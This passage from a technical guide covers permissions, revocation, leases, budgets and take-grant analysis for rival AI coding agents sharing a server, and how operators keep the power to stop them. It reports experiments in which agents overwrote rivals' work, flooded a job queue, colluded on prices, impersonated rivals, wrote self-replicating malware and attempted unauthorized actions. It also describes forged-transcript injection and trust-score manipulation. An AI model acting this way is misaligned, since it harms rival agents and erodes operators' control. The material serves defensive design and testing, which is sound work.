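meaning those that could trace a chain before the withdrawal and can't afterwards. This definition assumes that one valid chain is enough. A right that needs approval from two parties would require a different rule.

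The result depends on how the Go agent received its access:

| Grants of database access | Who loses access if the supervisor revokes the Rust agent's grant? | Can the Rust agent cut off the Go agent by withdrawing a grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor → Rust → Go | Rust and Go | Yes |
| Supervisor → Rust → Go, and supervisor → Go | Rust | No |
| Supervisor → Rust, and supervisor → Go | Rust | No |

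Who may revoke a grant determines the last column. VERA accepts a revocation only if it is signed by the domain of the party that made the grant. In the first arrangement, the Rust agent made the Go agent's only grant, so it can validly revoke that grant and lock the Go agent out.

The Go agent is protected only if at least one of its chains of grants contains no grant to or by a rival. The shortest such chain is a direct grant from the supervisor, so the supervisor should directly grant each rival every right it needs for its task. Sub-agents can receive narrower rights from their parent, because they should stop when the parent does. An agent may also lend a rival optional rights, since the rival can continue without them.

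The direct grants must be separate in practice. If all three shared a caretaker or an epoch, a single revocation would still disable every agent.

The second arrangement in the table also protects the Go agent, but only if the software follows the definition. A simpler system that removes everything below the withdrawn grant would cut off the Go agent despite its direct grant. Liu and colleagues replayed grants from 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, made up of 20 repetitions of each of 25 combinations of workflow and input. Agents had more than one grantor in 13 of those combinations. VERA preserved access in all 320 cases where a shared agent still had another valid grant, while the simpler system would have removed it every time.

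Simultaneous revocations can cause the opposite error. If the Go agent has grants from both the supervisor and the Rust agent, withdrawing only one leaves it with access. A system that evaluates the two withdrawals separately would therefore let the Go agent keep its access even when both grants end. The system has to remove both grants from the network before looking for a remaining chain.

### The records that revocation requires

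In the first two arrangements, both agents can use the database, so a table of current permissions would look the same. But revoking the Rust agent's grant has opposite results for the Go agent. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies what a system has to remember to get such decisions right.

The number of histories that a table of current permissions can't distinguish provably grows very quickly. Suppose the supervisor grants a right to the Rust agent, which passes it to the Go agent, which passes it to the TypeScript agent. Three additional grants could skip a step: supervisor to Go, supervisor to TypeScript, and Rust to TypeScript. Each may or may not exist, which gives 2³ = 8 histories with the same current access. Revoking every other grant to an agent would reveal whether one of these grants exists, because the agent would keep its access only if it did. The differences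 between the eight histories can therefore affect who keeps access after later revocations.

*N* agents have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 such optional grants. Ten agents therefore have 45 grants, which allow about 35 trillion histories. A program can easily store 45 yes-or-no facts, but a summary can easily leave one out.

Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases that had the same current permissions but needed opposite answers after a revocation. Given the full history, GPT-5.6 answered both cases correctly in 30 of 32 pairs. Given a short summary, it answered no pair correctly, because the summaries of the two cases were identical. In another test, two open-weight models updated their own records as events arrived. They answered 57 and 61 of 96 pairs correctly, compared with 94 and 88 when given an exact record.

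The supervisor should therefore keep a full record of grants in conventional software, outside any model's memory. It should also enforce its decisions. In 128 runs where the check was only advisory, a model attempted eight unauthorized actions, and all eight went ahead. In a separate set of 128 runs where a gate enforced the check, the model also attempted eight, and none went ahead.

Direct grants simplify this record. Choi and colleagues show that if each agent receives a right from only one source, the storage needed per right grows roughly in proportion to *N* log *N* instead of *N*². The supervisor no longer has to search for alternative chains.

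### Revocation triggered by suspicion

Automatic revocation can stop a harmful agent overnight, when no staff are watching. AgentCap, which issues a token for each tool call, gives every agent a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. According to Suresh and Gao, the default starting score is 0.8. A normal outcome raises the score to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*), and a suspicious one lowers it to 0.7*t*. Suspicious outcomes include refused requests and completed calls that the surrounding system labels as abnormal.

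Three suspicious outcomes in a row reduce an agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its right to write after the second, and after the third AgentCap revokes all its rights and puts it in a sandbox. Recovery is much slower. By the same formulas, an agent needs 79 normal outcomes to get from 0.56 back to 0.8.

A rival might be able to trigger this response, though this is an inference from AgentCap's rules that Suresh and Gao did not test. For example, the Rust agent could tell the Go agent that a job called `rust-bench` is stuck and ask it to stop the job. When the Go agent tries, the policy engine refuses because the job's name appears only in an untrusted message. This check protects the Go agent from manipulation, but the refusal also lowers its score, and two more such requests could put it in the sandbox.

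A rival could also make its actions look like the Go agent's, as agents did in Anthropic's experiment. AgentCap ties each token to one agent, which makes this harder unless the rival can use the Go agent's account or key.

Several changes would reduce the risk:

- The supervisor should identify the source of each action from the user ID that the kernel reports, and should never count one agent's complaint as evidence against another.
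- If a refused request came from a rival's message, the system should log it and alert the staff without lowering the recipient's score. Otherwise the rival controls the score.
- An automatic response should pause only the rights involved, such as deployment, for a few minutes. The agent's processes and files should remain intact, and a person should decide whether to stop it completely.

Each of these has a drawback. An agent that really is probing for weaknesses could have an accomplice send it messages to give it an excuse, and a short pause may not contain serious damage. The automatic response can be stricter for actions that would harm customers, such as deleting the production database, because a wrongly accused agent loses little by being blocked from them.

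### How the operator keeps the right to stop any agent

The supervisor may stop any of the three agents, and each agent has rights only over its own jobs and sub-agents. No agent may change the supervisor's program, its record of grants or the stored epochs. The staff give the supervisor orders over an authenticated channel that agents can't write to. An agent can report that a rival is misbehaving, but the report goes to the staff and has no automatic effect.

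To stop the Rust agent, the supervisor should act in this order:

1. It raises the agent's epoch, so that the tool server and other services refuse its existing rights.
2. It has each service discard the agent's waiting requests and confirm that it now rejects the old epoch.
3. It ends the agent along with its sub-agents and background processes.
4. It checks the server's process list, then reports any service that hasn't confirmed.

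If the supervisor ended the agent's processes first, queued requests could take effect before the services received the new epoch. Ending the processes first may still be better in an emergency, such as when an agent is deleting files. In either case, the supervisor should keep the agent's files and repository, because the staff may have stopped the wrong agent.

The staff also need a way to stop agents without going through the supervisor. On Linux, the service manager can start each agent as a separate service. The staff can then use their administrator account to run `systemctl stop rust-agent`, which by default ends all processes in that service. Queued requests may remain, so the staff should check those separately.

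### If the supervisor fails

When the supervisor crashes, nobody renews the agents' leases. If every right depended on a lease, all three agents would soon stop, so any agent that could crash the supervisor could disable its rivals. But if no right expired, the agents could keep deploying software with nobody in control.

The operator can avoid both problems by using short leases only for rights that affect production or shared services. Each agent keeps access to its own files, jobs and test server without a lease. During a failure, the agents can continue their development work but can't deploy anything.

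That arrangement can still favor one agent. If the Rust agent's backend already runs on port 8080, a freeze on deployments keeps it there, which may give the agent an incentive to crash the supervisor. The staff should treat a crash just after a deployment as suspicious, and the supervisor should limit the size and rate of requests from each agent.

The service manager can restart the supervisor automatically. The new process should read the grants and epochs from disk before it accepts any request. If that record is missing or damaged, the supervisor should choose new epochs that no earlier handle contains and issue only the rights that the staff originally approved. It shouldn't reconstruct the grants from what the agents report, because an agent could claim rights it never had.

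A backup supervisor shortens the interruption, but the two supervisors may then give conflicting orders. If the original lost its connection without crashing, it could return and restore a right that the backup has revoked. To prevent this, the supervisor role can have its own epoch number, which increases whenever a backup takes over. Services then reject orders that carry an older number.

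## Sharing a server or budget that several agents need

Suppose no agent can signal a rival's process, lock its account or revoke its rights. The supervisor has given all three agents the right to deploy to production, because the staff told each of them to replace the backend. The Go agent deploys its build to port 8080. The Rust agent then deploys its build there, which removes the Go version. Both agents had permission to deploy, and neither could do its task without it.

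Access rights determine whether an agent may act on an object, but not what happens when two permitted actions undo each other. To handle these conflicts, the operator can give each agent a separate place to deploy, let only one agent at a time control a shared one, reject changes that rely on outdated information, or group changes into transactions.

### Separate slots and a later decision

The supervisor can give each agent its own port, for instance 8081, 8082 and 8083. A small proxy that only the supervisor can change listens on port 8080 and forwards customers' requests to the old Python backend. When the three rewrites are ready, the staff test them and tell the supervisor where the proxy should send requests.

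This approach suits the example best because the agents can do nearly all of their work without touching anything a rival needs, and the staff choose both the tests and the winner. If the chosen backend fails, the supervisor can point the proxy back at the old one.

The operator has to pay for three running backends, and putting them on separate ports doesn't keep their data separate. If the Rust agent renames a column in a shared database, the Go backend may stop working. Each slot therefore needs its own copy of the database, and the staff must plan how to move the winning backend onto the live data.

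The supervisor should also assign names in advance. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a new code branch. Three agents built on one model could easily pick the same directory or port without intending to interfere.

### One owner at a time

Some things can't be copied, such as the live database. A lease can give one agent exclusive control of such a resource for a limited time. The danger is that an agent may stall while it holds the lease and then act after the lease has ended. Numbering the leases solves this:

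1. At 10:00, the supervisor gives the Go agent lease 7 on the production slot, valid for ten minutes.
2. At 10:09, the Go agent's deployment program confirms that the lease is valid, then freezes before it sends its request.
3. At 10:10, lease 7 expires. The supervisor tells the deployment service that the current number is 8, then gives lease 8 to the Rust agent.
4. At 10:12, the Rust agent deploys its build with lease 8.
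5. At 10:15, the Go agent's program resumes and sends its request, marked 7. The service refuses it because 7 is lower than 8.

Without the numbers, the late request would have replaced the Rust build.

The order in step 3 matters because a simpler service might only store the highest number it has received. That service would accept the late request if it arrived at 10:11, before the Rust agent had sent anything. The service must also compare the number and switch to the new build in one indivisible step, because lease 8 could otherwise begin after the comparison but before the switch. And it must check that the sender holds the lease whose number is on the request, or the Go agent could send its request with the number 9.

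The holder of an expired lease may already have acted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, use such numbers to block late actions, but never as evidence that an earlier action didn't happen. The Rust agent should therefore inspect the slot before it deploys.

Leases can also cause a deadlock. If the Go agent holds the database and waits for the production slot while the Rust agent holds the slot and waits for the database, neither can continue until a lease expires. The supervisor can avoid this by requiring every agent to request the database and the slot in the same order.

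Leases work well when each agent needs the resource briefly, for example to add a table to the database, and leaves it usable for the others. They don't resolve a conflict over which backend should run, because taking turns would move customers from a Go backend to a Rust one and then to a TypeScript one.

### Rejecting edits based on an old copy

A version check lets agents work at the same time without waiting for a lease. Suppose the Go and Rust agents both read version 12 of a shared configuration file. The Go agent saves its change, which creates version 13. If the Rust agent then tries to save a change based on version 12, the storage system rejects it, and the agent has to read the file again. Git similarly rejects an ordinary push from an agent that lacks the latest commits. A forced push overrides that protection, so the operator should block forced pushes to shared branches.

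Li and colleagues tested whether coding agents check that a file is unchanged before writing to it. They changed a file after an agent had read it but before the agent wrote to it. When a script issued the tool calls, only Claude Code's own write tool rejected the outdated edit. The write tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the newer content, as did shell commands in all three products.

When a model chose the actions, the newer edit survived in all 99 valid runs (69 with ordinary files and 30 with the agents' notes). The model either reread the file or added its text to the end. Li and colleagues excluded another 12 runs because the write did not finish.

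This is encouraging for agents trying to preserve each other's work. But all 99 runs used one model, and a perfect result in that many runs is still compatible with losing about 4% of edits. The model also had no reason to remove the other edit in these runs. In an Anthropic project described earlier, agents working on the Linux kernel overwrote each other's fixes.

A version check can't stop deliberate overwriting. After the refusal, the Rust agent can read version 13, see the Go agent's change and replace it. This second request is based on the current version, so it passes the check.

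### Transactions in Aegis OS

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, applies this to coding agents. Aegis OS gives each agent a private copy of the project and keeps a record of how the project looked when the agent started. When the agent wants to add its work to the shared project, the system does the following:

1. It compares the starting version, the agent's version and the current shared version.
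2. If another agent has changed different lines of the same file, it combines the changes.
3. If both agents have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it rejects the whole set of changes and reports the line numbers.
4. It can run a check, such as compiling the combined code, inside a sandbox.
5. If everything passes, it updates the shared project.

In one test, three agents changed different functions in a single file. When they wrote directly to the file, the last agent's version overwrote the other two agents' changes. With Aegis OS, all three changes remained and the program passed its tests.

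Zhao also tested changes that can't be combined. Aegis OS caught all ten cases in which two agents edited the same line, and all ten in which one agent renamed a function while another added a call to the old name. Comparing text would have missed the renaming conflicts because the edits were on different lines, but the compiler caught them.

These cases were designed to test the mechanism, and they don't show how often it would miss a conflict in ordinary work. The compiler catches only some errors. If the Go agent changed a price from dollars to cents and the Rust agent added code that expected dollars, the combined code might compile but charge customers the wrong amount. The protection also applies only if the agents' file changes and shell commands go through Aegis OS.

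By default, a person approves each set of changes before it reaches the shared project. The operator can instead approve an hour of changes in advance, with exceptions for files that could run code automatically, such as build scripts. With advance approval, the Rust agent could delete the rival Go agent's source directory, and the comparison would find no conflict if nobody had edited that directory in the meantime. Separate write permissions for each directory would prevent the deletion.

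The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it prevents | What a rival with valid access can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slots | One agent's deployment replacing another's | Compete for memory or any data the slots share |
| Numbered leases | Simultaneous or late changes | Replace the other's work during its own turn |
| Version checks | Accidental overwriting | Read the new version, then overwrite it |
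| Transactions | Half-finished and incompatible changes | Submit a complete, up-to-date change that removes the other's work |

### Why a shared deployment agent doesn't settle the dispute

The operator could take away the three agents' deployment rights and have one new agent deploy for everyone. This agent would then serve several people with different permissions and conflicting wishes. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, describes this situation as unsolved.

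In Silverlock's example, an agent works for both Alice and Bob, but only Alice may see revenue data. If the agent uses that data to summarize a discussion and Bob then asks about it, a full answer would leak information. Restricting the agent to what both may see would avoid the leak but make it less useful to Alice. Stored answers cause the same problem, because an answer prepared for Alice may later reach Bob.

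Existing standards can record who asked an agent to act, and on whose behalf. But Silverlock knows of no widely used system that tracks the permissions on each piece of information while a model reads it, combines it with other material and writes an answer. A system could label every item with its source and permitted readers, then check the labels outside the model before an answer goes out.

The proposed access model avoids the problem by giving each task one fixed source of authority before it starts. The Go and Rust migrations would be separate tasks, each properly authorized, and the access model has no rule for choosing between them. Silverlock also cites research in which AI models serving several users ranked conflicting goals inconsistently. A conventional program should therefore control the production slot and follow the staff's decision.

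### When requests crowd each other out

Agents can also block each other without changing the same thing. In the Anthropic experiment with a shared job queue, capacity was limited and the agents had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. In one run, the queue accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500.

Each agent had a reason to ask for a place more often, since a rival might otherwise take the next free one. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that whether this worked would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate.

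The queue can instead allow each agent one waiting request, serve the agents in turn and notify each one when its job starts, so that an agent gains nothing by asking 30 times per second. The queue should count an agent and all its sub-agents as one party, because the Rust agent could otherwise get more turns by starting more sub-agents. It also needs to discard excess requests efficiently, since even refusing millions of them takes processor time.

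### Limits on memory, processor time and storage

On Linux, the operator can use control groups to limit how much of the server each agent uses. A control group is a set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel measures and limits. Sub-agents and test programs normally start in the same group as the agent, so they share its limit.

Suppose the server has 32 GB of memory. The supervisor can limit each of the three agents to 8 GB, which leaves 8 GB for the production backend and everything else. If the Rust agent's build needs more than 8 GB, the kernel kills a process in its group, and the Go agent's process 4127 keeps running. With a limit of 16 GB each, the agents could use up the server's memory while staying within their limits, and the kernel might again kill process 4127.

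Control groups can also limit the number of processes and divide processor time. The operator can set a fixed maximum or give each group a weight. With equal weights, three busy agents get equal shares, and one agent can use the spare time when the others are idle. Disk space needs a separate quota, and a program outside the agents has to count requests to the model provider. The agents must not be able to edit their own limits or move their processes into another group.

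seL4 treats processor time as something a program must receive explicitly. The seL4 manual describes an optional configuration in which a thread can run only with a scheduling context, an object with a budget *b* and a period *p*. The thread may run for at most *b* microseconds in every *p*. A budget of 30,000 and a period of 100,000 would limit a single-threaded agent to 30% of one processor core. Only a program with a special control capability can set these numbers, so the supervisor should keep that capability.

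The budget is a maximum, and the kernel doesn't check whether the budgets add up to more than the available time. The kernel also runs higher-priority threads first. If the Rust agent had a higher priority and a budget of 100%, the Go agent might never run on that core, whatever its own budget. The supervisor has to choose budgets and priorities that leave enough time for every agent.

seL4 can also charge an agent for work that a shared service does on its behalf. A service can wait without any processor time of its own. When the Rust agent calls it, the agent lends the service its scheduling context until the service replies. The Rust agent then uses up its own budget if it sends the service a flood of requests. This requires trust in the service, which could keep the borrowed time by never replying.

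KeyKOS, an earlier capability system that grew out of work at Tymshare, managed storage through objects called space banks. A program obtained storage from a bank, which could have a limit. The bank's holder could create smaller banks whose use also counted against the larger one. On the example server, the supervisor could give each agent its own bank, so an agent that filled its bank would not use up a rival's storage. Destroying a bank could also reclaim all the storage that came from it. This is convenient for cleaning up after an agent, but no agent must have the right to destroy a rival's bank.

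### How a limit of 100 becomes 300

Suppose the staff allow 100 paid test deployments for the whole project. The supervisor holds a signed token with that limit and passes a copy to each of the three agents. Each copy follows the attenuation rule, because its limit is no higher than the original's. But together the three agents could make 300 deployments. If each agent also gave three sub-agents a limit of 100, the sub-agents alone could make 900.

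A signature shows that nobody has altered the limit, but it doesn't record how much of the limit other holders have used. *AIP* (2026) proposes an identity protocol for agents in which the budget in each token is a ceiling for that token, and the software running the agents has to track total spending.

The missing part is a shared ledger, a single record that every deployment must update. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, an individual draft for an internet standard, calculates the balance as

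remaining = total − consumed − reserved.

The service reserves one unit for each deployment, then records it as consumed just before the deployment begins. Checking the balance and making the reservation must be one indivisible step. Otherwise, if one deployment remained, the Go and Rust agents could both see it and use it.

All services that accept the token must use the same ledger. Two independent ledgers that each started at 100 would allow 200 deployments, and comparing them the next day would reveal the excess only after it had happened. Schrock requires a test in which at least three children request amounts that each fit within the parent's balance but together exceed it. The ledger may grant only requests whose total fits within that balance.

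#### Dividing the budget or sharing it

The supervisor can divide the 100 deployments in advance, for instance 34 for the Go agent and 33 for each of the others. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structured agent sessions, subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 units could give a child −50 and have 150 left. The ledger must therefore also reject negative amounts.

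Alternatively, the agents can share one budget. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, each sub-agent's spending also reduces its parent's budget, so the sub-agents together stay within the original limit.

A shared balance wastes fewer deployments than fixed shares, because an agent that needs extra can use those its rivals don't need. But the Rust agent could use all 100 on the first morning. Fixed shares prevent that, though the Go agent may run out while the TypeScript agent has plenty left. The supervisor could reserve 25 deployments for each agent and let them share the remaining 25.

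With fixed shares, agents can also keep working if the network fails, because each received its share beforehand. Agents that depend on a common balance have to wait. Zhu and Wang prove that disconnected parts of a system can't all remain free to spend the same unassigned unit without risking overspending.

#### Why a timeout should not refund the budget

A ledger can still lose count when a request has an unknown result. Zhu and Wang describe a budget of two paid actions, divided between workers A and B:

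1. B uses its unit.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a while, the controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's unit to the parent.
4. B receives that unit and spends it.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have made three payments on a budget for two. Every decision was reasonable given the information the controller had, except that it treated a missing reply as proof that no payment had been made.

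Zhu and Wang therefore keep a uncertain unit out of circulation until the service confirms the result. Their ledger places every unit in exactly one category, so that

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

A quarantined unit belongs to a request that may have taken effect. If nobody can ever determine whether it did, the ledger marks the unit as forfeited. Zhu and Wang tested the design with model checking, which explores a system's possible states, and by crashing two processes that shared a database. Usage stayed within the budget, and the tests detected a deliberately faulty version that refunded units after a timeout.

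The drawback is that agents may lose part of their budget. A rival could exploit this by making the Go agent's requests time out, for instance by overloading the deployment service. The budget would not be overspent, but the Go agent might be unable to deploy. The limits on each agent's requests therefore protect the budget as well as the service.

### Allocating resources by price

Fixed limits require the operator to guess what each agent will need. In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed in *Markets and Computation* that programs should buy computing resources from each other. The proposal builds on the idea, also used in the capability papers discussed above, that objects can affect each other only through references they hold. Such objects can trade without trusting each other, because one can't take another's memory or money.

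The supervisor might give each of the three agents 1,000 credits a day and charge them for processor time and memory, with higher prices when the server is busy. The Rust agent could postpone a large build until the evening, while the Go agent might pay more to finish an urgent test. The supervisor wouldn't need to understand either task. An agent that held memory for no good reason would have less to spend later.

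In a companion paper, Drexler and Miller designed an auction for processor time in which a program's bid can rise while it waits, so that programs with more money can't keep it waiting forever. They also proposed that programs pay rent to store the objects they use, and that a storage owner could remove an object when nobody paid for it.

Allocating resources by price has several problems when agents are in conflict. Someone still has to decide how many credits each agent receives, and that decision can determine who wins. An agent may also buy a resource mainly to keep it from a rival. The Rust agent could spend its credits on memory it didn't need just to stop the Go agent's tests, so the operator would still have to guarantee each agent a minimum. If the system removed a running process over an unpaid bill, an agent could also disable its rival by bankrupting it.

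Agents may also cooperate to distort prices. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market where each was supposed to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices through the public listings when they had no private channel. The experiment tested sellers, not agents bidding for computer resources, but bidders could plausibly keep prices low in a similar way.

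Fixed limits are easier to set and check than prices when three agents share one server. Prices might be worth the extra effort for hundreds of agents with changing needs. In either case, the production slot should not go to the highest bidder, because how many credits an agent will spend doesn't show which language the company wants.

### When to ask the operator

The permission system can handle most competition between agents without human help. An agent whose edit is based on an old version of a file can reread the file, and one that finds the queue full can wait. Because people tire of approval prompts, Silverlock would reserve human judgment for setting a task's limits and for high-risk actions within them.

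If agents can't all meet their goals by waiting or dividing the resource, the supervisor should ask the staff which goal takes priority. It can often find such a conflict before any agent starts if each task description lists what the agent must control exclusively at the end. For example, if three migrations all list port 8080, the supervisor can report that at most one can succeed, and the staff can correct their instructions or choose separate slots.

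Other conflicts will appear only later. The supervisor should pause the disputed action and ask in these cases:

- Two agents have replaced each other's work. One replacement may be a mistake, but if the Go agent deploys, the Rust agent replaces its build and the Go agent tries to deploy again, another attempt won't settle anything.
- An action would permanently rule out a rival's goal, for example by deleting data that its backend needs.
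- An agent reports that its instructions conflict with another agent's, and the supervisor's own records confirm the overlap.

The pause should cover only the disputed resource. If it stopped all work, the Rust agent could block its rivals by repeatedly declaring a conflict. The supervisor should also restore the last version the staff approved, which here is the Python backend. Leaving the latest deployment in place would give each agent a reason to deploy just before the pause.

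The supervisor should ask staff to choose between the agents' goals, for example, "Which backend should replace the Python version: Go, Rust, TypeScript or none for now?" A question like "Allow the Rust agent to deploy?" leaves out the conflict, and a tired staff member may approve the same request from the Go agent an hour later. The supervisor can attach test results it collected itself and a list of what each choice would undo.

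Once the staff have answered, the supervisor should change the permissions to match. If they choose Go, the supervisor leases the production slot only to the Go agent and withdraws the other two agents' right to deploy there. It also gives those two agents new instructions, because an agent that still has its old task has a reason to look for another way to complete it. If nobody answers overnight, the Python backend keeps serving customers and the agents can keep working in their own slots.

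## Testing the design and weighing its costs

Once an operator has separated the agents' accounts and set up a supervisor, they can graph who can act on whom to find which attacks are possible. They can also test live agents to see which of those attacks the agents try.

### A graph of who can disable whom

In the graph, every agent, program, account and shared file is a point. An arrow from one point to another means that the first can act on the second. Three agents form six ordered pairs, because the Go agent's power over the Rust agent is separate from the Rust agent's power over the Go agent:

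Go → Rust, Go → TypeScript, Rust → Go, Rust → TypeScript, TypeScript → Go, TypeScript → Rust

When all three agents can use `sudo`, every pair has a route for killing the target's processes and another for locking it out. Suppose the agents also belong to the `docker` group, can use the unrepaired clean-up service, and put their finished builds in one shared directory. Each agent tests its build by running it from there. The operator now removes the routes one at a time:

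| Change to the server | Pairs with a route to kill | Pairs with a route to lock out | A route that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | `sudo` |
| Remove `sudo` | 6 | 6 | Root access through Docker |
| Also remove the agents from the `docker` group | 6 | 6 | The clean-up service |
| Also make the clean-up service check who owns a process | 6 | 6 | The shared builds |
| Also give each agent its own build directory | 0 | 0 | Misleading someone who has the power |

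The shared builds are dangerous because the Rust agent can replace the Go agent's build with a program of its own. When the Go agent unknowingly runs the replacement, it runs under the Go agent's account. It can then kill process 4127 or, if SSH reads login keys from the Go agent's home directory, delete those keys. The first three changes make accidents less likely, but they don't lower either count, because a determined rival needs only one route.

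To find indirect routes, a reviewer can start by listing every party that can stop process 4127 directly, here the Go agent, the supervisor and the tool server. The reviewer then keeps expanding the list, as in the earlier search for who could receive a right, but this time also adds any party that can make a listed one act by sending it a request, changing its settings or writing a file that it runs or reads.

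If the Rust agent appears on the list, the reviewer examines each link in its route. Links that run through files are easy to miss because nobody sends a request. For example, Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all load a forged transcript record as a user message when they resume a session. If the Rust agent could write to the Go agent's transcript, it could give the Go agent an instruction that appears to come from its user.

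Programs that run the agents' code need the same attention. If the deployment service starts all three test backends under one account, the Rust backend can kill the Go backend, even though the agents have separate accounts. Each backend therefore needs its own account.

Some routes will remain, because the Rust agent could give the Go agent, the supervisor or the staff false information, and they might believe it. The reviewer should keep the arrows for these routes on the graph and mark them as uncertain. Other disabling actions, such as filling the disk, need their own arrows.

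### The take-grant model

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a formal version of this search, based on what is now called the take-grant model. For a very general model of permissions, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had proved that no algorithm can always decide whether someone could ever obtain a certain right. The take-grant model makes the question answerable by allowing rights to change in only four ways. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out the rules, which look like this for the three agents:

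- Take: if the Rust agent has a "take" right over the TypeScript agent, it can acquire any right that the TypeScript agent has.
- Grant: if the supervisor has a "grant" right over the Rust agent, it can give the Rust agent any right that the supervisor has.
- Create: an agent can create something new, such as a file or a sub-agent, and receive any rights over it.
- Remove: an agent can give up rights that it has.

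On a Linux server, an agent that can run code under a rival's account in effect has a take right over that rival.

If every point in the graph is an active party, one party can obtain a right over another, such as "stop", exactly when a path of take and grant arrows connects it to a party that already has that right over the same target. The conditions are more complicated when the graph includes passive objects such as files. In both cases, an algorithm that takes time proportional to the number of points and arrows can check whether a right can be obtained.

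The arrows in the path can point either way, because two cooperating parties can reverse the flow of rights. Suppose the supervisor can grant rights to the Go agent but can't take any from it. The supervisor creates a mailbox that it can take from, and gives the Go agent a grant right over the mailbox. The Go agent puts its right to stop process 4127 in the mailbox, and the supervisor takes that right out.

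The supervisor must be able to grant rights to all three agents, so it connects them all. The model's answer is therefore "yes" for every pair. That is correct but not very useful, because the answer assumes the supervisor will help with the attack.

Snyder's test for theft is stricter. The Rust agent steals a right if it obtains that right without any original holder granting it to anyone. Theft is possible only if the Rust agent can get a take right over one of the original holders, so it is impossible if nobody has a take right over any of them.

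On the example server, the supervisor can run code under the Go agent's account, which amounts to a take right. The answer is still "yes" unless the reviewer can show from the supervisor's code that the supervisor never passes this power on. Snyder counts such cases because someone who has a right could be tricked into helping a thief in other ways.

Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of parties that must act for a right to pass from one party to another. This helps a reviewer decide what to fix first. If the Rust agent can already run code under the TypeScript agent's account, it can take that agent's rights without help, whereas a route through the supervisor requires the supervisor to act too.

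#### What the model leaves out

The remove rule lets agents give up only their own rights, so the model can't represent one agent taking away another's access. A reviewer can add "lock" as a right over an account and check who could obtain it, but the model won't show what the victim loses when someone uses it.

The model also has no expiry times, spending limits or programs that check a request before acting on it. A party with a grant right can pass on anything it has. Miller and Shapiro argue that this kind of analysis, which considers only how access rights are arranged and ignores what programs do with them, led people to "prove" that capability systems couldn't enforce revocation or confinement.

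The analysis must also cover persuasion, because a message can influence an agent without giving it any rights. Bishop's *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* uses extra rules for the flow of information, such as one party reading what another has written. Under these rules, complete isolation means that neither rights nor information can pass between any two active parties. The three agents can't meet that standard while they share a repository and a supervisor.

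Bishop found that some security policies required changes to the basic rules. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, reaches a similar conclusion and applies an extended model to an existing computer system to look for weaknesses. For three agents, a drawing or a short script is probably enough. The model is still a useful warning that a grant arrow can carry rights in both directions.

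### A live test with rival agents

The graph shows what agents could do, but an operator also needs to know what they will try and whether the restrictions stop them from finishing their work. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given rival agents the same task under different permissions and compared the results. Anthropic does not report varying permissions in its rival-migration experiment. Pirch and colleagues tested whether one session of an assistant could affect another, but used prepared attacks instead of agents with conflicting tasks.

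An operator or researcher could fill the gap by repeating the migration task with three set-ups:

| Set-up | What each agent receives |
|---|---|
| Shared administrator rights | Its own account, with `sudo` |
| Separate accounts | Its own account and directories, with no route to root |
| Individually granted rights | The same, plus its own process-ID namespace, Landlock's signal restriction and a tool server that grants rights over single jobs |

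In the third set-up, no agent should be able to widen its own rights. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime with a suitable rule, which lets an agent issue grants to its children but never to itself.

Everything else should stay the same, including the model, the prompts and the four-hour limit. In all three set-ups, one deployment service should replace the backend on port 8080 whenever any agent asks. If only the third set-up gave each agent a separate port, the test couldn't show whether the ports or the rights had reduced the conflict.

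The test needs disposable machines with no customer data and no open connection to the internet, since the agents in Anthropic's experiment wrote self-replicating malware. It should count at least three things:

- Disabling actions attempted: anything from the inventory that an agent aims at a rival or the supervisor, whether or not it works.
- Disabling actions completed: attempts after which the target has stopped, lost access or lost work.
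- Tasks finished: rewrites that pass a fixed set of tests at the end of the run, from zero to three.

The last count should include rewrites that aren't in production. Only one can occupy port 8080, so counting deployed backends would give the same score to a run that produced three working rewrites and a run in which one agent destroyed the other two. It would also help to count the legitimate requests that were refused and the minutes customers would have been without service.

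The counts should come from records that the agents can't edit. The kernel can log attempts to send signals or change account files, and send the log to another machine. A program on that machine can test every minute whether each account still accepts logins. People who don't know which set-up a run used should decide which actions were aimed at a rival. A script that kills processes in a loop may make thousands of attempts, so the main result should be the share of runs with at least one attempt against a rival.

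An agent that checks its permissions and finds no way to kill a process may not try, so few attempts would not necessarily mean that the agents had become more cooperative. An agent may send its rival misleading messages instead, so the test should record those too.

A separate script should try every action in the inventory under each set-up, which tests the restrictions even if the agents happen to behave well.

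### What 120 runs without a lockout can show

Suppose the third set-up produces no lockouts in 120 runs. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 120, this gives about 2.5%. An operator who ran the agents every night at that rate could expect about nine lockouts a year. (The more common two-sided interval reaches about 3%.) Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, which makes it easy to plan a test:

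| Runs, all without a lockout | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

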